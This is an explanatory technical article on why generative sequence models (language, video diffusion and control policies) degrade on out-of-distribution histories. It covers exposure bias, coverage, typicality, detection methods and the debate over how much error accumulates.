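# Out-of-distribution histories in generative sequence models: why generation fails when the context is atypical

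## How a sequence model uses its history

A generative sequence model produces a text, a video or a series of actions piece by piece, with each new piece based on the earlier ones. Language models generate words, video diffusion models generate frames, and learned control policies generate the movements of a robot arm or a steering wheel. The model's history, also called its prefix or context, is everything it conditions on at a given step, such as earlier words, frames, actions or messages.

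Sequence models learn from recorded histories such as books, film clips and demonstrations by human drivers. In use, they also receive histories unlike these, and their output often gets worse. For example, text may start to repeat itself, video may blur or change colour, and a car may drift out of its lane. A history is *out of distribution* if it comes from a region that the training data cover thinly or not at all. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these failures, some of them easy to confuse with one another, and a range of remedies. Understanding the explanations and remedies requires knowing how training and generation use the history.

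### Next-token prediction

The starting point is an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of probabilities for its elements, each given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". For the sentence "Tom likes tea", the right-hand side is the probability that a sentence opens with "Tom", times the probability that "likes" follows "Tom", times the probability that "tea" follows "Tom likes". The equation is exact, so a model that can predict the next element from any history assigns a probability to every sequence.

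The product needs a final factor for a marker that ends the sentence. Without it, the probabilities of all sequences of each length would sum to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite (Ou, 2022, *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*).

A language model is a neural network that reads the history and computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary. (A token is a word or a fragment of one; whole words will do here.) The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

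p(token j | history) = exp(zⱼ) / (sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary)

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability after every history, however absurd the combination.

Training adjusts the network to make the data probable. Ou uses a corpus of three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea", the last with a grammatical slip of the kind that real data contain. The log loss of a sentence is minus the logarithm of its probability, which the chain rule splits into one term per token:

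loss = − log p(Tom) − log p(likes | Tom) − log p(tea | Tom likes) − log p(end | Tom likes tea)

The average loss over the three sentences is lowest when the model gives each name probability one third as the first word and probability 1 to everything that follows. This minimum loss is log 3, about 1.10 per sentence, and all of it comes from the first word, which no model could predict.

Every term in the loss conditions on the real preceding words. Early in training the network may well predict "like" after "Tom", but that prediction never enters the history, and the third term still conditions on "Tom likes". This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the network compute all the terms in parallel because the whole sentence is known in advance.

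To generate a sentence, the model samples a first word, say "Tom", and appends it to the history. It then samples a second word given "Tom", appends that, and continues until it draws the end marker. This procedure is called a rollout. From the second word on, the model conditions on its own output instead of the real sentences it conditioned on in training. This mismatch, together with the loss of quality it causes, is called exposure bias.

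This happens on a small scale in the running example. Suppose training leaves "like" with a probability of 1% after "Tom". This barely changes the loss, since the term for "likes" rises only from 0 to −log 0.99, about 0.01. But one in a hundred generated sentences that start with "Tom" will continue with "like", and the network then has to generate the third word from a history that does not appear in its training data.

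### Diffusion

A softmax needs a list of options, but an image is a long array of numbers, and nobody can list all possible images. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network can easily assign each image a positive number, but turning those numbers into a probability density requires dividing by their integral over every possible image, which is intractable. Diffusion models avoid the integral by learning to remove noise.

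First comes the noising, which requires no learning. Take a clean image x, shrink it a little and add random noise:

z = αₖ x + σₖ ε

Here ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, drawn separately for each pixel, and k is the noise level, running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The factor αₖ sets how much of the image remains, and σₖ sets how much noise is added. As k rises, αₖ falls and σₖ grows, until z carries no information about x.

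To reverse the noising, the network has to learn the score, ∇ log pₖ(z). Here pₖ is the density of noisy images at level k, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction in which log pₖ rises fastest. So at every possible noisy image z, the score points towards images that are more probable at that noise level. The normalizing integral, which is hard to compute, is the same for all images, so it drops out of the gradient.

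Following the arrow amounts to denoising. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives the exact link, known as Tweedie's identity:

average clean image given z = (z + σₖ² · ∇ log pₖ(z)) / αₖ

A single pixel illustrates the identity. Let the clean value be −1 or +1 with equal chance, and let αₖ = 0.8 and σₖ = 0.6. Suppose the noisy value is 0.5. Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.90 that the clean value was +1, so the average clean value is about 0.80. The score at 0.5 is +0.40, which points towards +1, the more likely clean value. Putting this score into the identity also gives 0.80.

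The network learns the score from examples in which the added noise is known. The training program draws a noise level and some noise, mixes the noise into a clean image to produce a noisy image z, and trains the network to predict the noise using a squared-error loss. Many clean images could have produced the same z, so the network minimizes the loss by predicting the average noise given z. That average equals −σₖ times the score.

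To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and moves through progressively lower noise levels. At each step, it adds together a rescaled copy of the current image, a term in the direction of the score and, in the standard sampler, a little fresh noise. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) gives this update in one line. At high noise levels, the score mostly moves the image towards the broad average of the data, and fine detail appears late in the process.

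The noise has a second use. Lai and colleagues note that training on clean images alone would constrain the score at those images but only weakly near them. Adding noise spreads each training image over the region around it, so the network also trains on damaged images. But this training covers only the image being denoised, not the other inputs the network conditions on.

### Video, block by block

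In a video the other thing is the earlier frames. Take a clip of sixteen frames, with the first four as history H and the remaining twelve as the block G that the model should generate. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *History-Guided Video Diffusion*, describe the procedure:

1. Fill the twelve positions of G with pure noise and leave the four frames of H clean.
2. Feed all sixteen frames to the network, which estimates the score of the noisy block given the history, ∇ log pₖ(G | H).
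3. Take one denoising step on G, leave H untouched, and repeat at the next lower noise level until G is clean.
4. For a longer video, make the last frames of G the new history and start again.

Generation runs an inner loop over noise levels and an outer loop over time. The outer loop is a rollout in the same sense as before, except that each step produces a block of frames instead of a word. In ordinary training, the history frames come from real clips, as in teacher forcing, although some newer models add noise to them too, at an independent level for each frame.

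A sampled word is either right or wrong, but a generated frame is almost always slightly wrong, such as a little too dark or too soft, and step 4 passes that error on. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a next-frame model trained with teacher forcing continues a video beyond the length it was trained on, slight errors accumulate until the output breaks down.

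### Guidance

A diffusion model often follows its condition too loosely. The usual cure is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for images with class labels. Song and colleagues apply it with the history as the condition. At every denoising step the sampler replaces the conditional score by

∇ log pₖ(G) + ω · [ ∇ log pₖ(G | H) − ∇ log pₖ(G) ]

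- G is the block of frames at noise level k, and H is the history.
- ∇ log pₖ(G) is the unconditional score, the network's estimate when it cannot see the history.
- ∇ log pₖ(G | H) is the conditional score, the estimate when it can.
- ω is the guidance scale, a number that the user picks.

The term in brackets is the change in the score due to the history. By Bayes' rule, it equals the gradient of log pₖ(H | G), which points in the direction that makes the new frames fit the history better. With ω = 0 the model ignores the history, with ω = 1 the formula gives the conditional score, and a larger ω deliberately goes beyond the conditional score. For example, if the unconditional score at some pixel is 0.4 and the conditional score is 1.0, then ω = 2 gives 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6. Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w = ω − 1.

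One network can supply both scores. During training, Ho and Salimans remove the condition from a random fraction of the examples, so the network learns to work with and without it. Guidance reduces variety. In their toy example with three classes of points, stronger guidance pushes each class away from the others and squeezes it into a smaller region. They also caution that the Bayesian interpretation holds only for exact scores, and a network's estimates need not be the gradient of any probability.

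Collecting terms gives (1 − ω) times the unconditional score plus ω times the conditional score. This multiplies any error in the conditional score by ω, including errors caused by an unfamiliar history.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what has happened so far. The simplest way to learn one is behaviour cloning: record an expert, then fit a model that predicts the expert's next action. With the log loss this is next-token prediction with actions as tokens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) writes out the match from the side of language. The prompt and the tokens so far are the situation, the next token is the action, and the text in the corpus is the expert's demonstration. Behaviour cloning then maximises

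the sum, over demonstrations and steps h, of log π(aₕ | z, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁)

where π is the policy, z now stands for the prompt and aₕ for the action at step h. Apart from the letters, and a sign, it is the loss for "Tom likes tea".

For a self-driving car, the history also contains camera images, which depend on the policy's earlier actions. If the car turns slightly late, it ends up nearer to the kerb, and the next image shows the kerb from an angle that the expert rarely or never saw. The well-known result is that the car slowly drifts off the road, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives as its example.

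### What the loss leaves open

In all three cases the training loss is an average over histories in the data. Lai and colleagues show that minimising the log loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model, which measures how much the two differ. This divergence is an average over samples from the data. When the chain rule is used to split it into one term per history, each term is weighted by how often that history occurs in the data, so a history that never occurs has zero weight.

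The six different words in the toy corpus can form 36 two-word histories, but the data contain only three of them: "Tom likes", "John likes" and "Alice like". A model that stores a separate prediction for every history could put all its probability on "tea" after the unseen history "Tom like", or all of it on "Alice", and the training loss would be 1.10 either way. Larger corpora still leave most histories unseen, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ histories of ten tokens.

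Real networks share parameters between histories instead of storing a separate prediction for each, so what they learn from one history carries over to others. This is why they can handle new sentences. Ou's own model for the three sentences looks only at the previous word. After "Tom like" it continues with "tea" at probability 1, because "tea" followed "Alice like". The guess is reasonable, but it comes from the model's design, and no sentence in the data supports it. The model also gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" exactly the same probability, though only the first is grammatical. Each contains one unseen step, and after that step the probabilities for the next word must again sum to 1, so the model continues with full confidence. Ou traces this to the normalisation at every step, and shows that a model which normalises only over whole sentences ranks the correct one higher.

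A model can encounter histories outside its training data in three ways. First, it can produce them itself, for example by sampling "Tom like" or rendering a frame slightly too dark during a rollout. Second, someone else can write them. A user can type "Tea likes" and ask for a continuation, or write words into a conversation under the model's name. Third, a history can combine familiar parts in a way the training data doesn't. For example, "Alice likes" is correct, and the corpus contains both words, but never one after the other.

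## What makes a history out of distribution

A definition of out-of-distribution histories has to separate harmless novelty from novelty where training does not determine the next prediction. Absence from the training data cannot be the criterion, because almost every long history is new, and language models routinely continue twenty-word sentences that nobody has written before.

### Zero support and thin coverage

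Let p be the distribution that the training data come from, and h a history. The true probability of the next element x is a ratio:

p(x | h) = p(h, x) / p(h)

The probability that x follows a history h is the probability that a sequence begins with h followed by x, divided by the probability p(h) that it begins with h. The histories with p(h) > 0 form the support of p. Outside the support, this ratio is 0/0, so the data define no correct prediction.

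In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) study a small artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aabb". No sentence begins with "abaa", so the training loss doesn't constrain the probabilities a model outputs after it. The researchers trained a transformer on this language and then gave it impossible beginnings eight letters long. These prompts broke the rule that all the a's come first, but in 43.7% of cases the finished string still followed the other rule, that there are equally many a's and b's. They trained two more models with an extra loss term, using helpful data for one and poisoned data for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, yet they followed the equal-number rule at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, meaning the tendencies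 of the network and its training procedure, rather than to the data.

Image models trained on the same range can also behave differently outside it, though here the condition is a number instead of a history. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models to draw an arrow at a requested angle between 45° and 315°. Ten training runs, differing only in their random seed, all learned the training range. Outside it, four runs had average errors below 2°, three were off by 8° to 15°, and three failed badly near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images from the same range changed accuracy outside it by no more than noise.

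With thin coverage, p(h) is small but positive. A correct prediction exists, but the loss weights each history by its frequency, so training does little to make the model learn it. Suppose a group of histories makes up a millionth of the data, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true next-element distribution and the model's is 5 on each. That roughly means the model gives the right word less than 1% of the probability it should have, yet the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts that consist of many worked examples. For any positive divergence, however small, they can construct a model within that divergence of the true distribution that still gives the wrong answer on long enough prompts, where the true distribution would give the right one.

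Collecting more data from the same source eventually fixes thin coverage, where a history is possible but rare, but it can't fix zero support, where the source never produces that history. The two are hard to tell apart in real text because a finite corpus cannot distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion, and the web contains very strange documents. Thin coverage is probably the usual case for language models. The clear examples of zero support are artificial, such as formal grammars or a hard limit on the length of training sequences.

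### Why long histories are prone to it

The training data needed to cover the same fraction of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the history, as Song and colleagues argue for video. If each step offers ten options, there are a million possible histories of length 6 and a trillion of length 12. A training set of 100,000 examples covers at most a tenth of the first and a ten-millionth of the second. Covering a tenth of the histories of length 12 would take at least 100 billion examples.

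The count is too pessimistic because it treats all histories as equally common. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that long texts from a language model must fall into a vanishingly small subset of all grammatical texts. If only two of the ten options were plausible at each step, there would be 4,096 plausible histories of length 12, and 100,000 examples could easily cover them. This concentration lets the examples cover somewhat longer histories, but the number of plausible histories still grows exponentially with length and would reach a trillion again by length 40.

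Most predictions need only a small part of the history. If each element has ten possible values and the next one depends on three fixed positions out of twelve, only 1,000 combinations matter, and each appears an average of 100 times in 100,000 examples. The same is true for a history of length 12,000. Song and colleagues limit their claim to models without a built-in preference for such sparse dependence.

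Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of the reply in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They studied sequences in which k relevant tokens appear among independently drawn background tokens, and the answer depends only on the k tokens. They showed that if k stays fixed as sequences grow, an idealised attention head (the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use) trained on short sequences also predicts well on longer ones. The proof needs a locality assumption that usually fails in practice, but giving related tokens the same position number can replace that assumption. In experiments on synthetic tasks, performance on longer sequences improved steadily as k shrank.

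They also show why some such assumption is necessary. If the learned model is wrong on even one long sequence, it fails completely on a test distribution that puts all its weight on that sequence.

Whether training covers a history therefore depends on which parts of the history the model uses. "Tom like" is covered for Ou's model, which uses only the previous word, but is entirely new for a model that stores a separate prediction for every history. The "region" in the definition is best understood as the set of histories that share the features the model's prediction depends on. A history is out of distribution for a model when training contained few or no examples from that set.

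### Hard cases

Low likelihood cannot be the criterion for calling a history out of distribution, because even the most likely history can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with 100 heads, so real data consist of sequences with roughly 60 heads. Sequences with 90 or more heads have a combined probability of about 2 in 100 billion, so a network trained on a million real sequences will almost certainly not have been trained on any of them.

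Information theory has a name for what 100 heads lacks. A sequence of n elements is *typical* if its average surprise is close to the entropy H, the average surprise expected from the source:

| −(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

Here ε is a small tolerance. For this coin H is 0.673, and about 95% of sequences of 100 tosses have a surprise per toss within 0.04 of H. The surprise of 100 heads is 0.511 per toss, far below that range. But an atypical history doesn't always cause an error. A model that ignores the history still predicts the next toss correctly after 100 heads, because the tosses are independent.

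**Familiar parts in a new combination.** Whether a new combination of familiar parts causes trouble depends on how many other combinations the model trained on. In experiments that combined properties such as colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues found that models trained on many combinations with few images each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images each. Language models can manage combinations absent from their training data. *Skill-Mix* (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could write text on a given topic that uses several given skills at once. With common skills filtered out, GPT-4 fully succeeded in about 12% of cases with five skills and 8% with six. The researchers calculated that more than a third of these successes were combinations the training data never contained, by multiplying estimates of how often each skill and topic occurs in training text. This calculation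 assumes that skills occur together no more often than chance, which may not be true.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes a cleaner test, in which a small language model practised arithmetic puzzles through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The researchers removed every solution of the form A/B+C, and all longer solutions built from it, from the data for this training. The model learned the form anyway, first in short puzzles and later in long ones. It could already write such expressions before the training, but very rarely did so for the puzzles they would solve.

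**The history can be longer than any in training.** Such a history has zero support, since a model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens has no data on longer ones. Some models still predict well on these histories, and others fail. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied recurrent models, which compress the history into a state of fixed size and predict from that state and the current token. In Mamba-2, one such model, the values in the state are spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048, the last position covered in training. Prediction can get much worse over the same range. They argue that the model overfits to the states it reaches in short sequences that start from an empty state. Consistent with this, they found that a small Mamba-2 model began to fail on longer sequences only after extended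 training.

They tested the explanation by starting training sequences from the final state of an unrelated sequence. After 500 training steps of this kind, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000. The original models had failed because training never included states like those that long sequences produce. Size alone was not the problem, since the repaired model's states were larger than the original's at almost every position. Transformers have a similar difficulty with position numbers, because a token at position 5,000 has a number that short training sequences never use. Golowich and colleagues describe one remedy, which splits a short training text in two and gives the second half much higher position numbers, so that the model trains on the whole range.

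**A false history can still be in distribution.** "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but it is grammatical and a common mistake. The training data include many wrong texts and cover ones like this well, so by the definition it is in distribution. A proof in textbook style with a slip in its third line is harder to classify. The style is common, but that particular slip may be rare, and the answer depends on whether the model's next prediction uses it. Detectors of unusual wording would miss both errors. *D-Score* (2026) addresses fluent, plausible statements that are false by looking for signs of falsehood in the model's internal activations.

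### Detecting atypical histories

A generative model can assign high likelihood to inputs unlike its training data, so the obvious test for an out-of-distribution history, flagging it if the model gives it low probability, can miss some cases. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses an example from an image model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gives higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training images, yet it never generates a house number.

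They suspect the same effect as with the coin. For 3,072 independent standard normal values, one for each colour value in one of these photographs, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 from that point. Their test therefore compares the average surprise of a batch of inputs with the average over the training data, and flags the batch if the two differ too much in either direction. They set the threshold by resampling held-out data. The test detects the house numbers in several cases where plain likelihood fails, though results vary widely between generative models.

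The test would also flag 100 heads, but it would miss 60 heads followed by 40 tails, because the average surprise of that sequence equals the entropy exactly. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every test based on a single statistic fails to detect some kinds of abnormal data, even when it uses the true distribution. For example, suppose we toss the coin 100 times and sort the results so that the heads come first. Sorting doesn't change the likelihood, so no test based on likelihood alone can tell sorted sequences from unsorted ones better than guessing. A detector therefore needs some assumption about what kind of abnormality to look for.

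Zhang and colleagues also doubt that typicality explains the house numbers. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs, even with infinitely many samples, so its true probability there is plausibly zero. If so, the high likelihood is the model's error. The coin example shows that typicality matters even for a perfect model, but it does not establish why the image model gave house numbers a high likelihood. Estimation error is worth taking seriously in language models because a softmax cannot output zero, so the model always overestimates the probability of a history outside the support.

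A further difficulty with video frames is that their densities depend on how the data is represented, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Rescaling brightness nonlinearly stretches some regions of image space and squeezes others, which can change how the same images rank by density. This problem does not apply to tokens, because they are discrete and have probabilities instead of densities.

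Recent detectors for language-model inputs mostly measure distance from a reference set. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into vectors using three text encoders and compare it with its nearest neighbours in a set of about 40,000 harmless prompts. On one benchmark of offensive language, their detector catches 95% of harmful texts while flagging 2.0% of harmless ones, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method. However, the detector treats unusual prompts as harmful. The harmful and harmless examples also come from different datasets, so it may partly be separating texts by source rather than by harm.

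Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, supports that worry. He measured detectors by the chance that an abnormal text gets a higher score than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. One detector reached 0.919 on spam messages, but only 0.530 when he compared messages of similar length. On hate speech, a distance-based score did worse than guessing, at 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples with the same features reached 0.644. Hateful texts were farther from the reference set on average, but they clustered more tightly, so many individual ones were closer to it than normal texts were. Saghir notes that "out of distribution" here means different from the reference set, not absent from the model's pretraining data. A low score is therefore weak evidence about coverage in the sense used above.

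Other detectors are more specialised. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses information from individual tokens to detect unsuitable inputs to summarisation and translation models, such as a cooking recipe given to a news summariser. *TrajAD* (2026) checks the step-by-step records of language-model agents for abnormalities. It creates abnormal examples by altering correct records and then continuing them. General-purpose models struggled to tell the abnormal records from the correct ones, and a detector trained for the task did better.

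One can also measure a history's effect on the model, rather than how strange it looks, by running the model on two histories that differ in one respect. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compare the next-token probabilities given the full history with those given only its recent part, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. If the full history gives "tea" 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1, and the shortened one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the measure is 0.3. In ordinary text, very distant tokens should barely affect the prediction, but in Mamba-2 models that failed on long sequences, removing the earliest tokens changed it a lot.

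Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, kept the facts and the question fixed and varied only the filler between them. With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. The masked case rules out distraction, leaving the distance between the facts and the question as the difference. These models are from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The method works for any model and can also test whole conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends restarting a failed conversation with the same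 information, because this can work significantly better than continuing.

In such comparisons, a difference between the model's answers is evidence of a fault only if both histories contain all the information needed to answer, because a model should change its answer when a relevant fact is removed.

### What failure looks like

Song and colleagues found that standard video models produced blurry, inconsistent frames after slightly unusual histories and unrecognisable ones after extreme camera rotations. They list blowing up and overfitting to irrelevant features as common symptoms. Both can be measured in recurrent language models, whose states keep growing after the sequence passes the training length and whose predictions depend too much on the oldest tokens.

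Generated text can stay fluent while its reasoning fails. In an example from Du and colleagues, the model must calculate x3 = x2 + 46, given that x1 = 100 and x2 = x1. Without filler, it answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it restates all the conditions correctly and works out that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it says x2 is unknown.

Copying is a less reliable symptom of an unfamiliar history because the sampler's settings can also cause it. A video model may repeat the last frame, which is consistent with the history but contains no motion. Song and colleagues also get nearly frozen videos on a standard benchmark when they set the guidance scale to 3 or more. Changing either the history or the settings while keeping the other fixed can show which is responsible.

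## Exposure bias: trained on real histories, run on generated ones

The best-studied source of out-of-distribution histories is the model's own output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that teacher forcing leaves a network unprepared for its own mistakes. One wrong word could put it into a state that no training example had produced, where further mistakes were more likely. Researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already noticed the same problem.

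Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), because training exposes the model only to real data and never to its own predictions. They expected the resulting errors to accumulate quickly.

Neither paper directly measured the harm from exposure bias. Ranzato and colleagues' new training method also addressed a second fault, that training scored single words while evaluation scored whole sentences. Its better results therefore don't show how much harm exposure bias had done. Bengio and colleagues got better captions by mixing the model's own words into the training histories, but they also got a smaller improvement by mixing in random words. For parsing, they wrote that the benefit might come from reduced overfitting instead.

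### Mismatch, harm and error propagation

Discussions of exposure bias often merge three claims. The first is that models are trained on real histories but generate from their own, which is a fact about the procedure. The second is that this mismatch makes the output noticeably worse, which is an empirical question. The third, more specific claim is that errors propagate, meaning that a mistake early in a sequence causes further mistakes later. The first claim can be true without the third. For example, a model that ignores its history still has the mismatch, but a wrong word can't affect what it generates next.

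Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) tested the third claim in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*. Translations tend to get worse towards the end of a sentence, and researchers usually blamed error propagation. Wu and colleagues trained some models to write from left to right and others from right to left. If error propagation were the main cause, a right-to-left model should do worse on the left half, which it writes last. But from German to English, the left half scored higher in both directions, with 10.17 BLEU against 8.39 for the right half when the model wrote from left to right, and 9.41 against 7.83 when it wrote from right to left. BLEU counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human reference. In Japanese, the right half was better in both directions. The researchers attribute this to sentence structure, since English tends to put its more predictable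 material early and Japanese late.

They then gave the models the earlier words of the reference translation in place of their own. Scores rose in every case, and the half generated last gained more in all eight combinations of language pair and generation direction. From English to Chinese, for example, the left-to-right model gained 1.70 points on the first half and 2.64 on the second. Wu and colleagues conclude that error propagation exists but that earlier work overstated its role.

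Even these gains probably overstate the harm from mistakes. A sentence has many correct translations, and BLEU measures overlap with the one in the reference. Supplying the reference's first words removes any errors the model would have made there, but it also shows the model which correct translation to continue.

### A lack of generalisation

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that training on real histories follows from combining the chain rule with the log loss and is not a flaw in itself. If a model fitted the true distribution exactly, the histories it generated would be distributed like real ones and the mismatch would disappear. In the three-sentence example, a model that had learned never to write "like" after "Tom" would never have to continue "Tom like".

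Schmidt therefore describes exposure bias as a lack of generalisation, judged by a standard that researchers usually leave unstated. That standard cannot be log loss on test data, because log loss treats all sentences outside the test set alike. Suppose the test set contains only "John likes tea", and two models give that sentence the same probability. If one model puts 10% of its probability on "Alice likes tea" and the other puts 10% on "tea tea Tom", they get the same loss, although only the second will generate nonsense.

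On this view, remedies that replace or mask words in the training histories work as regularisation: they discourage the model from relying too closely on the exact training examples. Bengio and colleagues got a benefit from random words, which fits this explanation. But Schmidt's argument doesn't settle how large the problem is, because no real model fits its data exactly. The size depends on how well a model predicts after its own slightly wrong histories compared with real ones.

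### Swapping the history

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how well a model continues real text and its own text. The model, a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, wrote the next 20 words after each history. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should be much better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the history.

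For histories of 20 to 60 words, replacing generated text with real text changed the automatic quality and diversity scores by less than 1%. Histories of 80 or 100 words gave similar results. On a scale from 0 to 5, human ratings of the continuations' quality differed by 0.02 to 0.04 points between the two kinds of history. Ratings of consistency with the preceding text differed by 0.11 to 0.13 points, but part of that gap is unavoidable because it is harder to be consistent with a worse text.

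Scores of this kind could miss a fault in the predictions themselves, so He and colleagues also defined a ratio that compares next-word probabilities:

EB-C = (average distance from the truth after the model's own histories) / (average distance from the truth after real histories)

The distance is between the model's probabilities for the next word and the true ones. An EB-C of 1 means the model predicts equally well after real and generated histories. In a small example adapted from theirs, A and B are equally likely at every step. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it gives A a probability of 0.9, an error of 0.4, while after B it correctly gives A a probability of 0.5. Real histories start with A half the time, so the average error on the second word is 0.2. Generated histories start with A 90% of the time, which raises the average error to 0.36, so EB-C is 0.36/0.2 = 1.8.

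The true probabilities for real text are unknown, so He et al. used one trained transformer as the true distribution, generated a training set from it, and trained a smaller transformer on that set. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.03 and did not rise with length. Shuffling the words of the real histories raised the ratio to about 1.9, so the measure is sensitive to bad histories.

They argue that the log loss makes cases like the A/B model unlikely. If the model predicts better after B than after A, then B was probably more common in the training data, so the model should also generate B more often. This is convincing for histories that appear in the training data, but it doesn't cover a history like "Tom like", which never appears there and which the model still occasionally generates.

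He et al. also found that when the model was given a shuffled history, its text improved as generation continued. They suggest that this *self-recovery* offsets the mismatch between training and generation and keeps errors from building up.

### Accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure borrowed from imitation learning, the study of policies that copy an expert. The expert here is an *oracle*, a model that stands in for the true distribution. The error at one step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle's next-token probabilities to the model's. Two quantities summarise these errors up to length l:

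- R(l) is the sum of the errors over l steps when the histories come from the model.
- ε(l) is the average error per step when the histories come from the oracle.

If bad histories did no harm, R(l) would equal l · ε(l). The accumulated error and the percentage of excess error compare the two:

AccErr(l) = R(l) / ε(l)

%ExAccErr(l) = 100 · (R(l) − l · ε(l)) / (l · ε(l))

For example, suppose a model's average error on the oracle's histories is 0.1 per token. If its average error were the same on its own histories, its total error over 500 tokens would be 50, giving an accumulated error of 50 / 0.1 = 500 and no excess. If the total is 70 instead, the accumulated error is 700 and the excess is 40%.

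Arora and colleagues applied this to the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as the oracle. The model continued 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512. Accumulated error grew faster than length. The total excess depended on how the program chose each token:

| Method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases |
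|---|---|---|
| Greedy (always the most probable token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps the five best candidates) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Ordinary sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scores 0.03 for repetition. Arora and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that accumulated error causes repetitive text. Repetition could also cause the error, because once greedy decoding starts looping, the history is one that the oracle would almost never generate, and a large error follows. Greedy and beam search also produce histories that differ from the model's own samples, so ordinary sampling gives the best estimate of how much harm the training mismatch does.

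Perplexity, the standard score for language models, does not measure this excess. It is the exponential of the average log loss per token on real text. In the experiment, log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on the oracle's histories but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own histories.

### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly due to the length of the histories. Arora and colleagues found that the percentage of excess error grows roughly in proportion to length. If their 39% for ordinary sampling applies to about 500 tokens, the excess over the first 60 would be around 5%, not far from the 1% to 3% that He and colleagues measured on histories of that length.

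The distance measures differ too. Suppose a word has a true probability of 10% of coming next, and the model gives it 1% after one history and 0.01% after another. Total variation distance, one of the two measures that He and colleagues used, rises only from 0.09 to 0.10, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence rises from 0.14 to 0.60. If a model's own histories mainly cause it to rule out words that it should allow, the Kullback–Leibler divergence will show much more harm.

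The choice of oracle is a more serious difficulty. Both measures need a correct prediction to compare with the model's after a history the model has generated, but no correct prediction exists for histories outside the support of the data. In the artificial setting of He and colleagues, the larger transformer defines the true distribution, so its predictions are correct by construction. Arora and colleagues use their oracle as an approximation to real text, and it may be unreliable on the histories of interest. Their oracle was also fine-tuned on Wikipedia while the tested model was not, so some of the excess may come from the model drifting into a different style.

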